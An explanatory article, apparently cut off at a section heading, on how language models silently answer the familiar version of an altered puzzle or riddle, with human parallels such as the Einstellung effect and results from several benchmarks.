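# How language models change a question to fit its familiar textbook version

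## What it means to answer a different question from the one asked

Language models sometimes answer a question that is similar to the user's but not the same. They drop a condition, add one, or carry out a more common task than the one the user described, and the reply reads as though it answered the original request. Famous puzzles show this most clearly because their usual answers are so well known. It also happens in mathematical research, where a model can correctly prove an easier statement than the open problem it was meant to solve.

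One often-repeated example is an altered version of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use the case to ask whether it is right to kill one person to save five. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of altered riddles and thought experiments, keeps this setup, except that the five people are already dead and the one on the other track is alive. Pulling the lever would kill one person and save nobody, so there is no longer a dilemma.

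In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all judged it permissible to pull the lever in the ordinary trolley problem, on the utilitarian ground that fewer people die. Each gave its confidence as 5 out of 5. A ChatGPT reply in Temple University's *ChatGPT Transcript* began by calling the question "the classic trolley problem", then gave the utilitarian case for pulling the lever and the deontological case for doing nothing, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. These replies are sensible for the ordinary problem, but a model that gave either of them to the altered prompt would be weighing one death against five that have already happened.

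Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A famous puzzle appears many times in that text, nearly always with the same answer. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, using examples and ratings of good replies. Reasoning models get additional training to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer; OpenAI's o1 models of late 2024 were the first to become widely known. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks score only the final answer.

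### Posed, intended, familiar and answered questions

A single exchange can involve four questions. The posed question is the one stated in the prompt, with all its conditions. The intended question is the one the person meant to ask. These two are usually the same, but they can differ when the prompt is badly worded. For example, someone might type "five dead people" and mean five people who are about to die. The familiar version is the well-known problem that the posed question resembles. The answered question is the one the model's reply actually answers, and a reader has to infer it by asking what question the reply would make sense for.

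A silent substitution occurs when a model answers a different question from the one posed and does not say so. The model changes the question to fit its familiar version when it makes a silent substitution and the question it answers is closer to the familiar version than the posed question is. This definition applies regardless of whether the final answer is wrong or what the model "meant" to do.

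Some borderline cases fall outside the definition because the model answers the question asked but makes a mistake in carrying out the task. For example, when Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to count the letter L in "LOLLAPALOOZA", it found five instead of four.

A simplification that the model announces also doesn't count as answering a different question. Williams and Huckle asked for the best way to find the fastest of six horses by racing them. The answer is to race all six together, since nothing in the question limits how many can run at once. The wording resembles an interview puzzle about 25 horses and a track that holds only five. A reply might point out that the question sets no limit and then offer a plan in case only three horses fit on the track. The user could see the extra assumption and ignore it. Gemini 1.5 Pro instead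 told the user, under the heading "The Problem", that all six horses could not race at the same time, and went on to organise heats. This substitution is still silent, because Gemini presented the added condition as part of the question and didn't tell the user it was a change.

A correct answer can hide the behaviour. Suppose the five people on the trolley's track are already dead, but a model treats them as living, decides that killing is worse than letting die, and declines to pull the lever. "Do not pull" is the correct answer to the altered prompt, but the reasoning belongs to the ordinary dilemma. A benchmark that checks only final answers would count this as a success. Williams and Huckle's marking scheme would catch some of these cases, because it gave a correct answer with an incorrect thought process 60% rather than full marks. Counting wrong answers also includes errors that are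 not substitutions, such as the miscounted L's.

### Human precedents

Psychologists have described something similar in people. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a quantity of water with three unmarked jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several such problems, people met one with jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The practised method still works, but adding 15 and 3 is much quicker. Many people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people without the practice used the short one. Luchins called this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental setting or attitude. Psychologists also call it fixation or mental set.

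Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, measured how the effect grows with practice. They divided 81 undergraduates into groups that solved between 0 and 40 problems requiring the long method, then gave them two problems that allowed either method. Of those with no practice, 76% used the short method on both, compared with 22% after one practice problem and 7% after 40. Another problem could be solved only by the short method. It was more like an altered puzzle, because the habit led to a wrong answer instead of a slow one. With no practice, 95% solved it, compared with 43% after 40 practice problems. A warning can help people overcome the habit. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022).

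*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) proposed that many errors of judgment share a mechanism, attribute substitution, in which a person who has to assess something that does not come readily to mind assesses something related that does. This changes the question, whereas people in Luchins's task keep the question and apply an old method to it. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman explained that someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer based on how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. In his words, respondents "offer a reasonable answer to a question that they have not been asked".

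The evidence for this came from an experiment by Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky. They wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., and told participants enough about its origin to show that it was unreliable. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Because the sketch was unreliable, the third group should have relied on the size of the fields, and Tom tended to resemble students in the smaller ones (the correlation between resemblance and size was −0.65). Instead, the third group's rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Because separate people had judged resemblance, the researchers could see that the third group had in effect answered that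 question instead of the one about likelihood. An experimenter can test a language model in the same way, by giving it the altered puzzle and the original in separate conversations and comparing the replies.

Kahneman also considered the objection that respondents may simply have understood the question differently, which can be raised about models too. He accepted that this could happen, since someone might reasonably hear a question about who will win a basketball game as one about which team is stronger. But he thought it very unlikely that educated people take "probable" to mean "similar". He thought instead that they know what they have been asked but fail to notice that they are answering a different question, and that they correct or abandon the answer once they notice.

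The visible behaviour closely resembles silent substitution. In both, a nearby question with a ready answer replaces the one on the page, without any warning. But Kahneman and Frederick's account concerns hard questions replaced by easier ones, whereas an altered puzzle is often far easier than its familiar version. Racing six horses together takes no thought, for example, yet some models organised unnecessary heats. Familiarity leads to the answer in such cases, and the familiar question is only sometimes the easier one. "Failing to notice" also describes a person's awareness, and a model's text does not establish whether anything in the model corresponds to it.

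Researchers have tried to apply the human concepts directly to models, with mixed success. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) tested models for fixation and Einstellung using word-grouping puzzles from the television quiz *Only Connect*, which contain deliberately misleading clues. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tried to induce a mental set in two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o by placing worked examples in the prompt. Contrary to what Luchins's results would predict, the examples improved performance and did not change the number of steps the models took. The paper still infers a mental set because the models needed several steps where people need one, but this is weak evidence, since models may write out steps for other reasons. Unlike Luchins's participants, who acquired their habit in a single sitting, models acquire their habits with famous puzzles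 mostly from training.

People and models also differ in how well they can hold back a practised response. In June 2026 EurekAlert!, a research news service, reported a study in which models had to name the colours of printed words instead of reading the words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% with five words to 15% with forty, and the researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. People are also better practised at reading than at naming colours, but they can keep to the task through long lists. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists weak inhibitory control, meaning a poor ability to suppress a default response, among the basic failings of language models. The human experiments therefore provide useful terms and a good test design, but they do not show that the same mechanism operates in models.

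### The early record, 2024 to early 2026

Williams and Huckle were among the first to measure the problem, in a paper from May 2024. They wrote 30 questions that most adults would find easy and gave them to seven models that April. Twelve were puzzles that copied the form of popular ones but differed in a critical respect; the rest tested things like counting, spatial sense and general science. GPT-4 Turbo did best with an average of 38%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 35%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro came last with 16%. Fourteen people who took the same quiz averaged 86%.

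Williams and Huckle's game-show question is the clearest example. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Because of this, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In Williams and Huckle's version, the host opens no door and only asks whether the contestant would like door 2 instead of door 1. Each door has a one-in-three chance, so switching makes no difference. Claude 3 Opus named the Monty Hall problem and told the user that it is "always to your advantage to switch".

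The individual replies are better evidence of substitution than the overall scores. Williams and Huckle kept a question only if at least one of the models failed it, so the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions in general. With only 30 questions, the margins of error are also wide, and the 95% interval for GPT-4 Turbo runs from 23% to 55%. Fewer than half of the questions were altered puzzles, so the averages mix substitution with other kinds of mistake. GPT-4 Turbo itself suggested the game-show question when the researchers asked it for puzzles it might get wrong.

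*Misguided Attention*, which cpldcpu started in the same month, collects altered puzzles almost exclusively. Its stated expectation is that a model should solve each problem as written, and its explanation for failure is that many models mistake the prompt for the unmodified problem, which is so common in their training data. The page draws the parallel with the Einstellung effect as well. Contributors added dozens of prompts, of which these are typical:

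| Familiar version | What the altered puzzle changes | Answer to the posed question |
|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger's cat may be alive or dead when the box opens | The cat is dead when it goes in | The chance that it is alive is zero |
| A farmer must get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river | Only the goat has to cross | Take the goat across, in one trip |
| Monty Hall, with one car and two goats | Two cars and one donkey, and the host reveals a car | Keep the first door |
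| One question to one of two guards must reveal the safe door | The safe door is unlocked and has an exit sign | Leave |
| The chance that two of 30 people share a birthday | The chance that at least two do not share one | Almost certain |

Some of the prompts keep almost nothing of the original puzzle except its characters. In one, the wolf and the goat are business partners and the cabbage is an undercover detective who needs help gathering evidence. According to cpldcpu, many models still included a river crossing in their answers.

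In the notes to the November 2024 version, cpldcpu recorded that only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had solved the trolley prompt, and that every model tested gave a long solution to the simple river crossing. These are one developer's observations, reported without a count of attempts, so they are best read as a record of what users were seeing at the time. In the same notes, cpldcpu wrote that the o1 models did markedly better because a chain of reasoning lets a model correct an earlier mistake before it replies.

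Other early results agree that reasoning models did better. Lingo, Arroyo and Chhajer (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP*, tested six models on a question set that included Williams and Huckle's trolley item, in which the trolley is rolling away from the five people. The reasoning model o1-preview already did well. GPT-4o's score rose by 66% when the prompt told it to take each statement literally and list the details before solving anything, which suggests that its errors came partly from misreading the questions rather than from a lack of ability. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (May 2025) found that most models without such reasoning still struggled with many of Williams and Huckle's questions. Progress on public question sets is hard to interpret, however, because the questions might enter training data,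 as Williams and Huckle warned, and a model that has learned an altered puzzle and its answer can treat it as another familiar version.

New releases did not always improve on earlier ones, either. *Same Questions. New Models. Mixed Results* (2026), from the blog Machines Do It Better, tested eight OpenAI models on 14 easy questions on 2 January 2026. GPT-5 answered all of them correctly. The newer GPT-5.2 made a counting slip with the letter r in "strawberries" and also failed a riddle about a boy called Albert, whose father has a brother named Donald. The riddle says that Donald has three nephews, Huey, Dewey and one more. The third is Albert, but the names suggest Louie, the third nephew in the Disney cartoons.

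## Answering the well-known puzzle instead of the altered one

It is hard to tell from the early collections why models fail altered puzzles, since a model that fails one may just be weak at puzzles of that kind. Two larger studies, one of logic puzzles in 2025 and one of riddles in 2026, tested each model on both the original and altered versions. In both studies, every model did better on the full set of originals, even though the altered versions were meant to be far easier.

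### Ninety-seven famous puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. One puzzle has a row of 100 closed lockers. In the original, the first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on until 100 people have walked past. A locker ends up open only if its number has an odd number of divisors, which is true only of perfect squares, so ten end up open. In the altered puzzle, only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 open, but Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

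Ten models attempted all the puzzles in both forms, and four people marked the final answers. Models that the researchers tried as markers often rejected correct reasoning because it differed from the original puzzle's solution.

| Model | Original puzzles (%) | Altered puzzles (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
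| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |

The four reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 and R1) scored highest on the altered puzzles, but even o3 scored 13 points lower on them than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest on the originals, dropped 31 points. These figures come from the paper's table of scores, which doesn't match the range of 9.1% to 54% that its text gives for the gaps.

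The scores exaggerate how often models fail on altered puzzles in general. The researchers asked the puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try another change if the models didn't. Puzzles that models handled well were therefore unlikely to be included. This selection has less effect on comparisons between models, and the steady improvement from GPT-4o to o3 is probably real.

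### Traces of the original solution

The annotators also read the solutions to see how many of the wrong answers came from the original puzzles. They looked for "context corruption", the paper's term for wrong or unnecessary material, such as an assumption or a reasoning step, that comes from the original puzzle or its solution. They left out o3 and R1, which often gave only a final answer. Of the other models, Gemini 1.5 Pro had context corruption in 80 of its 97 solutions, GPT-4o in 76, o1 in 38 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.

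Across the eight models, about 73% to 91% of the wrong answers contained something from the original puzzle. For example, o1 got about 39 altered puzzles wrong, and 32 of those solutions contained such material. Ordinary slips, like the miscounted letters in Williams and Huckle's quiz, can account for only a minority of the failures.

In the most extreme cases, which Malek and colleagues call "delirium", a model gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original's. o1 did this on 22 puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20, about a fifth of the set each. One of o1's cases was an altered version of Kahneman and Tversky's Linda problem. The original describes a 31-year-old woman who cares about social justice and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. "Bank teller" is correct, because every feminist bank teller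 is also a bank teller. The altered puzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. The second option is correct because the prompt already states it as fact. o1 set out the two options of "the classic form", explained why adding a condition can never make an event more likely, and concluded that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller. This is a clear silent substitution, because the reply mentions the classic problem but presents its solution as the answer to the prompt.

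GPT-4o solved only 19 of the altered puzzles, and even among these correct solutions, 13 contained material from the original puzzle.

Models sometimes borrow from a puzzle other than the one the prompt most resembles. In one case, o1 copied the solution to an unrelated puzzle that also involved socks. In other cases, such as a river crossing, the model seemed to detect the change but gave an excuse for using the usual solution anyway, which is a different failure from missing the change. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which also tested models on altered versions of familiar puzzles, found a similar overall pattern, with models keeping their old reasoning more often than not.

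### The chameleon puzzle

One of the 97 puzzles shows how a reply can reach the right answer and still contain the solution to the original puzzle. In the original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Could they all end up the same colour?

Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third. The difference between the counts of the two colours that met stays the same, because both fell by one. The difference between either of those counts and the third changes by three. So the difference between any two counts always leaves the same remainder when divided by three.

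If all the chameleons became one colour, the other two colours would both have zero members, a difference of zero. That can happen only if two of the colours start with a difference divisible by three. Here the differences are 2 (between 13 and 15), 2 (between 15 and 17) and 4 (between 13 and 17). None is divisible by three, so the answer is no.

The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which matches the number of yellow ones, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one. After those 15 meetings, all 30 have turned maroon, and the original 17 bring the total to 47. The answer is therefore yes, and a reader can see this without algebra.

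o1 answered yes, but got there by adapting the proof for the original. It defined a quantity S as the remainder when P + 2Y is divided by three, where P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, and noted that no meeting changes S. At the start, P + 2Y is 15 + 30 = 45, so S is 0. If all 47 chameleons were purple, S would be 2. If they were all yellow it would be 1, and if they were all maroon it would be 0. Only the maroon ending matches the starting value, and o1 concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon.

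The argument correctly rules out an all-purple or all-yellow island, but it doesn't prove that an all-maroon one is possible. Three purple chameleons on their own have the same S as three maroon ones, yet they can never turn maroon because they have no chameleon of another colour to meet. To prove that the answer is yes, o1 needed to give a series of meetings that turns every chameleon maroon, and it never mentioned the obvious one.

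This case is closer to Luchins's water jars than to a silent substitution, since o1 used the new numbers and correctly answered the question in the prompt. But the practised method for the water jars was only slow, while o1's was the wrong type of argument, because it can show that an ending is impossible but not that one can be reached. Gemini 1.5 Pro also started by dividing the numbers by three and looking at the remainders, and its final answer was wrong.

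### The same logic in a different setting

To test whether the altered puzzles are confusing for some reason unrelated to their famous originals, Malek and colleagues disguised 64 of them whose answers were numbers or categories. They prompted o1 and a Gemini Flash model to rewrite each altered puzzle with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic, then checked the results and edited some. In one puzzle, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, they both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off just as the purple and yellow chameleons did, but the text no longer looks like a famous puzzle.

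All nine models in this test did better on the disguised versions than on the undisguised ones. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 53% to 70%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66% and o1 from 50% to 59%. o3 gained the least, from 75% to 80%. Familiar wording is the most natural explanation for the gap, because the logic was the same in both versions.

The true effect of the wording is probably smaller than these gains suggest, because the way the puzzles were selected widens the gap. The procedure kept a disguised version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, while the undisguised puzzles were in the set partly because models failed them. The sample is also small, so o3's five-point gain is only about three of the 64 puzzles. On this subset, o3 did slightly better on the altered puzzles than on the originals (75% against 73%), so its loss on the full set does not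 appear in every set of puzzles.

In a control by Malek and colleagues, GPT-4o solved a third of the undisguised puzzles but half of the disguised ones, so it could often do the reasoning when nothing in the prompt pointed to a famous solution. This suggests that familiar wording made the models less likely to use reasoning they were capable of. The researchers take their results as a sign that models imitate training data instead of truly reasoning, but the control makes that broader conclusion hard to accept in full.

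### Riddles with the trick removed

The 2025 study assumed that its altered puzzles were easy for people but didn't test anyone. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gave models and people the same questions. It changed a few words in each of 30 riddles so that solving them no longer needed a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Another riddle asks which of three doors is safest when they lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The answer is the lion's door, because the lion must have starved. In the altered version, the first door leads to an empty room and the lion hasn't eaten in three days, so the first door is safest.

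Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered six questions on paper, three from each set, with no time limit. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%.

The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy to answer as written. They are weaker evidence that people and models reason differently, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had seen many of the riddles in training. Someone who had memorized the original might also get the altered version wrong, much as practice misled Crooks and McNeil's students.

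Fascendini and colleagues also classified the reasoning behind each answer as literal or inventive, meaning that it relied on wordplay, double meanings or other tricks. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick that wasn't needed. People's errors on real riddles were more evenly split, with 57.6% coming from taking the question too literally. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the models' answers, and it agreed well with a human coder on a sample of 240.

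The published percentages, including the 90.8%, don't separate silent substitutions from another kind of error. A model makes a silent substitution when it gives the original puzzle's answer, such as "the lion's door," but it can also invent a new trick because it assumes the question must contain one. Both errors come from treating the prompt as a riddle.

Some of the altered riddles also have more than one defensible answer. The cowboy's horse could still have been named Sunday even if he left on a Monday, and the main scoring accepted this. The models did much worse on the altered riddles both under this scoring and under a stricter version that accepted only one answer. Another riddle originally asks whether a circle, a square or a triangle is largest, and the answer is the triangle because the word has the most letters. The altered version offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and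 a large rectangle. "Rectangle" is right, but it is also the longest word, so a model could count letters and still be marked correct.

Another objection is that someone who asks such an odd question may well have meant the usual riddle, in which case it is sensible to expect a trick. But this objection is about what the person meant to ask rather than the question they asked.

### Remembering the original

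The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The last column of the table shows how many of the original riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| Model | Real riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) | Originals completed almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
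| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the original riddles and lowest on the altered ones. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that recalled the fewest originals scored highest on the altered versions.

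For each model and riddle, Fascendini and colleagues then measured recall, meaning how closely the model's continuation matched the real text, and compared it with the model's accuracy. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original riddle but 0.76 times as high on the altered version. If a model would otherwise get a question right half the time, its accuracy would rise to about 59% on the original and fall to about 43% on the altered version.

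This is good evidence that knowing the original interferes with answering the altered version, because a generally weak model would do worse on both. It is still a correlation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a model can remember a riddle and still answer the altered version. It recalled as many originals as Claude Opus 4.6 but used a trick on only about 3% of the altered riddles, compared with 78% for Opus. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average score on the altered riddles would fall from about 51% to 46%.

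Recall is harder to isolate in other kinds of test. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. After the researchers deleted some of the examples, three frontier models still gave answers that could not follow from the remaining text. The models may have remembered the published answers or guessed from patterns in better-known languages, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

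### Longer reasoning and newer models

None of the nine models in the riddle study used extended reasoning. This could matter a great deal, since the reasoning models did best on the altered puzzles in 2025. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended reasoning in March 2026. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%, the best of the eight models. GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

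Most of Tang's 100 questions are about everyday situations rather than famous puzzles, so the small benefit from extended reasoning may not carry over to altered puzzles. In one question, the user needs to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. A model that recommends walking has answered a much more common question about how to cover a short distance.

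Tang also found that extended reasoning lowered accuracy on some kinds of question. GPT-5.4, for example, lost 27 percentage points on questions about common physics misconceptions. But each category has only five questions, and the reported totals imply three attempts at each, although Tang states ten. With three attempts, a 27-point loss would be only four answers out of 15. Tang also had no human comparison group, so the claim that any adult would find the questions easy is untested.

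*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark from Meta first published in May, includes an altered river-crossing puzzle. In the usual version, the farmer can take only one item at a time and needs seven crossings. In the altered version, you weigh 60 kg and have a raft with a limit of 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage weighs 1 kg, and a 1 kg dove provides 5 kg of lift when you hold it. The goat still can't be alone with the wolf or the cabbage.

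Taking everything at once would weigh 77 kg, which is too heavy, and two crossings would leave you back where you started, so you need three. You take the goat over, which brings the raft to exactly 70 kg, and return alone. You then take the wolf, the cabbage and the dove together, at 67 kg after the lift. The old rule about what eats what still applies, but the weights allow a much shorter solution.

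Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark, each at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.796 out of 1. The marking gives separate credit for ruling out one crossing, ruling out two, demonstrating the three-crossing plan and stating the answer, and weights each mark by the judge's confidence. A model could lose marks for leaving out a step, so the score doesn't show that the models gave the textbook answer a fifth of the time.

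The four models did much worse on another example from the same benchmark. John von Neumann's solution to the well-known problem of getting a fair result from a biased coin is to toss it twice, count heads then tails as "heads" and tails then heads as "tails", and start again if both tosses match. In the version by Patel and colleagues, a cricket umpire has no coin, only a die with an unknown bias. The umpire normally assigns half its sides to heads and half to tails, then asks a captain to call. This is already the easiest fair method, because neither captain knows the bias and so neither can exploit it. The four models averaged only 0.323, and Patel and colleagues report that models overwhelmingly proposed elaborate procedures such as von Neumann's.

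So a model can still answer a familiar problem instead of the one it was given, even when it reasons at length. These examples can't show how often this happens, because the benchmark's guidelines called for problems that at least two of three frontier models would fail to solve.

The evidence for the newest models is indirect. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes a test of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. On SimpleBench's own November 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 17.8%, o3 53.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6%, according to a summary by Tabbit. The human average, based on only nine people, is 83.7%.

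Newer models are much better at questions whose obvious answer is wrong. But SimpleBench doesn't pair its questions with famous originals, and its standard prompt includes a request for "the most realistic answer", which may encourage a model to look beyond the obvious one. The altered-puzzle studies did not include GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

In the most recent direct measurements, from early 2026, the gap between real and altered riddles was 10 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43 for GPT-5.4 and 63 for Claude Opus 4.6, all without extended reasoning. The gap is probably smaller in the latest models, especially when they reason before answering, but nobody has measured it yet.

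## Reading a condition and then overriding it

A model that gives the usual answer to an altered puzzle may have missed the change, or it may have noticed the change and then disregarded it. The final answer is the same either way, so it's impossible to tell from a score which happened. Repeating the condition might prevent the error if the model missed it, but is less likely to help if the model restates the condition correctly and then concludes that the user can't have meant it.

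Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked for "reasoning rigidity", their term for when a model understands a condition but overrides it anyway. One of their examples alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, each pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so starting from one newborn pair, the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model without long reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

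Another prompt explicitly stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. In that puzzle, a stack of discs has to be moved between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing any disc on a smaller one. The model treated the statement as a typo and reasoned about the Tower of Hanoi. A third question was adapted from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. In the original, z is a complex number at a distance of 4 from zero, so it could be any point on a circle. The altered version specifies that z is a positive real number, but models still treated it as a complex number at that distance from zero.

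The rabbit and Tower of Hanoi cases are the clearest examples because the reasoning addresses the condition before rejecting it. The error on the AIME question could come from simply overlooking the words "positive real".

When a model overrides a condition in its written reasoning, someone who reads the full text can see where it reinterprets "permanently" as "temporarily". But many products hide or shorten this text, and if the final reply gives only a Fibonacci number, nothing in it shows the user that the model changed the question.

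### How the test questions were made

To measure how often this happens, Jang and colleagues built a test set called ReasoningTrap with 84 mathematics questions and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics questions, they started with 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and 130 of the hardest problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark. They had GPT-4o-mini propose five altered versions of each problem, 1,100 in total. They instructed it to use unusual conditions that would lead to a different solution and answer, and not merely to change a number.

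OpenAI's o4-mini then solved each altered question and checked whether it was consistent, differed from the original and had a solution. A person with mathematical training reviewed the questions that passed. Only 34 of the 450 altered AIME problems and 50 of the 650 altered MATH500 problems remained.

The puzzles resemble those of Williams and Huckle, whose work Jang and colleagues drew on. In one, an infinite parking garage is only partly full, and the attendant has to find room for another car. The wording recalls Hilbert's hotel, where a full hotel with infinitely many rooms makes space by moving every guest along, but here the driver can just take an empty space. In another, the solver has to measure three gallons with a set of jugs that includes a three-gallon jug. All 80 puzzles are variations on ten basic ideas, so they provide less independent evidence than 80 unrelated puzzles would.

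The filtering did not remove every faulty question. Jang and colleagues printed six of the mathematics questions with their solutions, and three of the six have problems:

- One asks for every real x, other than 1, for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The published answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct.
- One assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, with a to f taking six consecutive values, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The published solution reaches 1/36. But (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller.
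- One asks for the least possible value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

The six examples show that a model could answer a question correctly and still be marked wrong, but they are too few to estimate how many of the 84 questions are faulty.

The marking could also reject correct answers. For the mathematics questions, Jang and colleagues removed things like units and required an exact match. This suits the original AIME questions, whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, but one of the altered questions has the answer 264(√749 − 7)/√851, which a model could write in several equivalent ways. The marking may therefore explain part of any difference between a model's scores on the original and altered questions.

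### Accuracy when the condition was understood

Ordinary accuracy, which the paper calls pass@1, is the share of all answers that are correct. To separate overriding from misreading, Jang and colleagues introduced p-pass@1, where the p stands for perception. It counts only the answers whose reasoning shows that the model understood the condition:

p-pass@1 = (answers that are correct and show understanding) / (answers that show understanding)

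Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, the number of attempts in most of the main experiments. In 13 attempts, the reasoning shows that it understood the condition, and 4 of those 13 reach the correct answer. Its p-pass@1 counts only those 13 attempts, so it is 4/13, or about 31%. If the other three attempts are all wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 4/16, or 25%. The nine failures among the 13 might be overrides, but some could be plain errors of arithmetic or logic, because understanding a condition doesn't guarantee a correct solution.

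GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer showed understanding, based on the question, the reference solution and the first 15 paragraphs of the tested model's reasoning. It was instructed to say "true" if part of the reasoning resembled any step of the reference solution. This is a loose test of understanding. A model might state the condition accurately but then follow none of the reference steps, or it might share a routine step with the reference solution without understanding the condition.

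The test works especially badly for models whose full reasoning is hidden, such as o4-mini. The published percentages imply that o4-mini gave 378 correct answers to the puzzles, and that the judge found no understanding in 91 of them. The model is unlikely to have solved that many altered puzzles without understanding them.

### Switching long reasoning on

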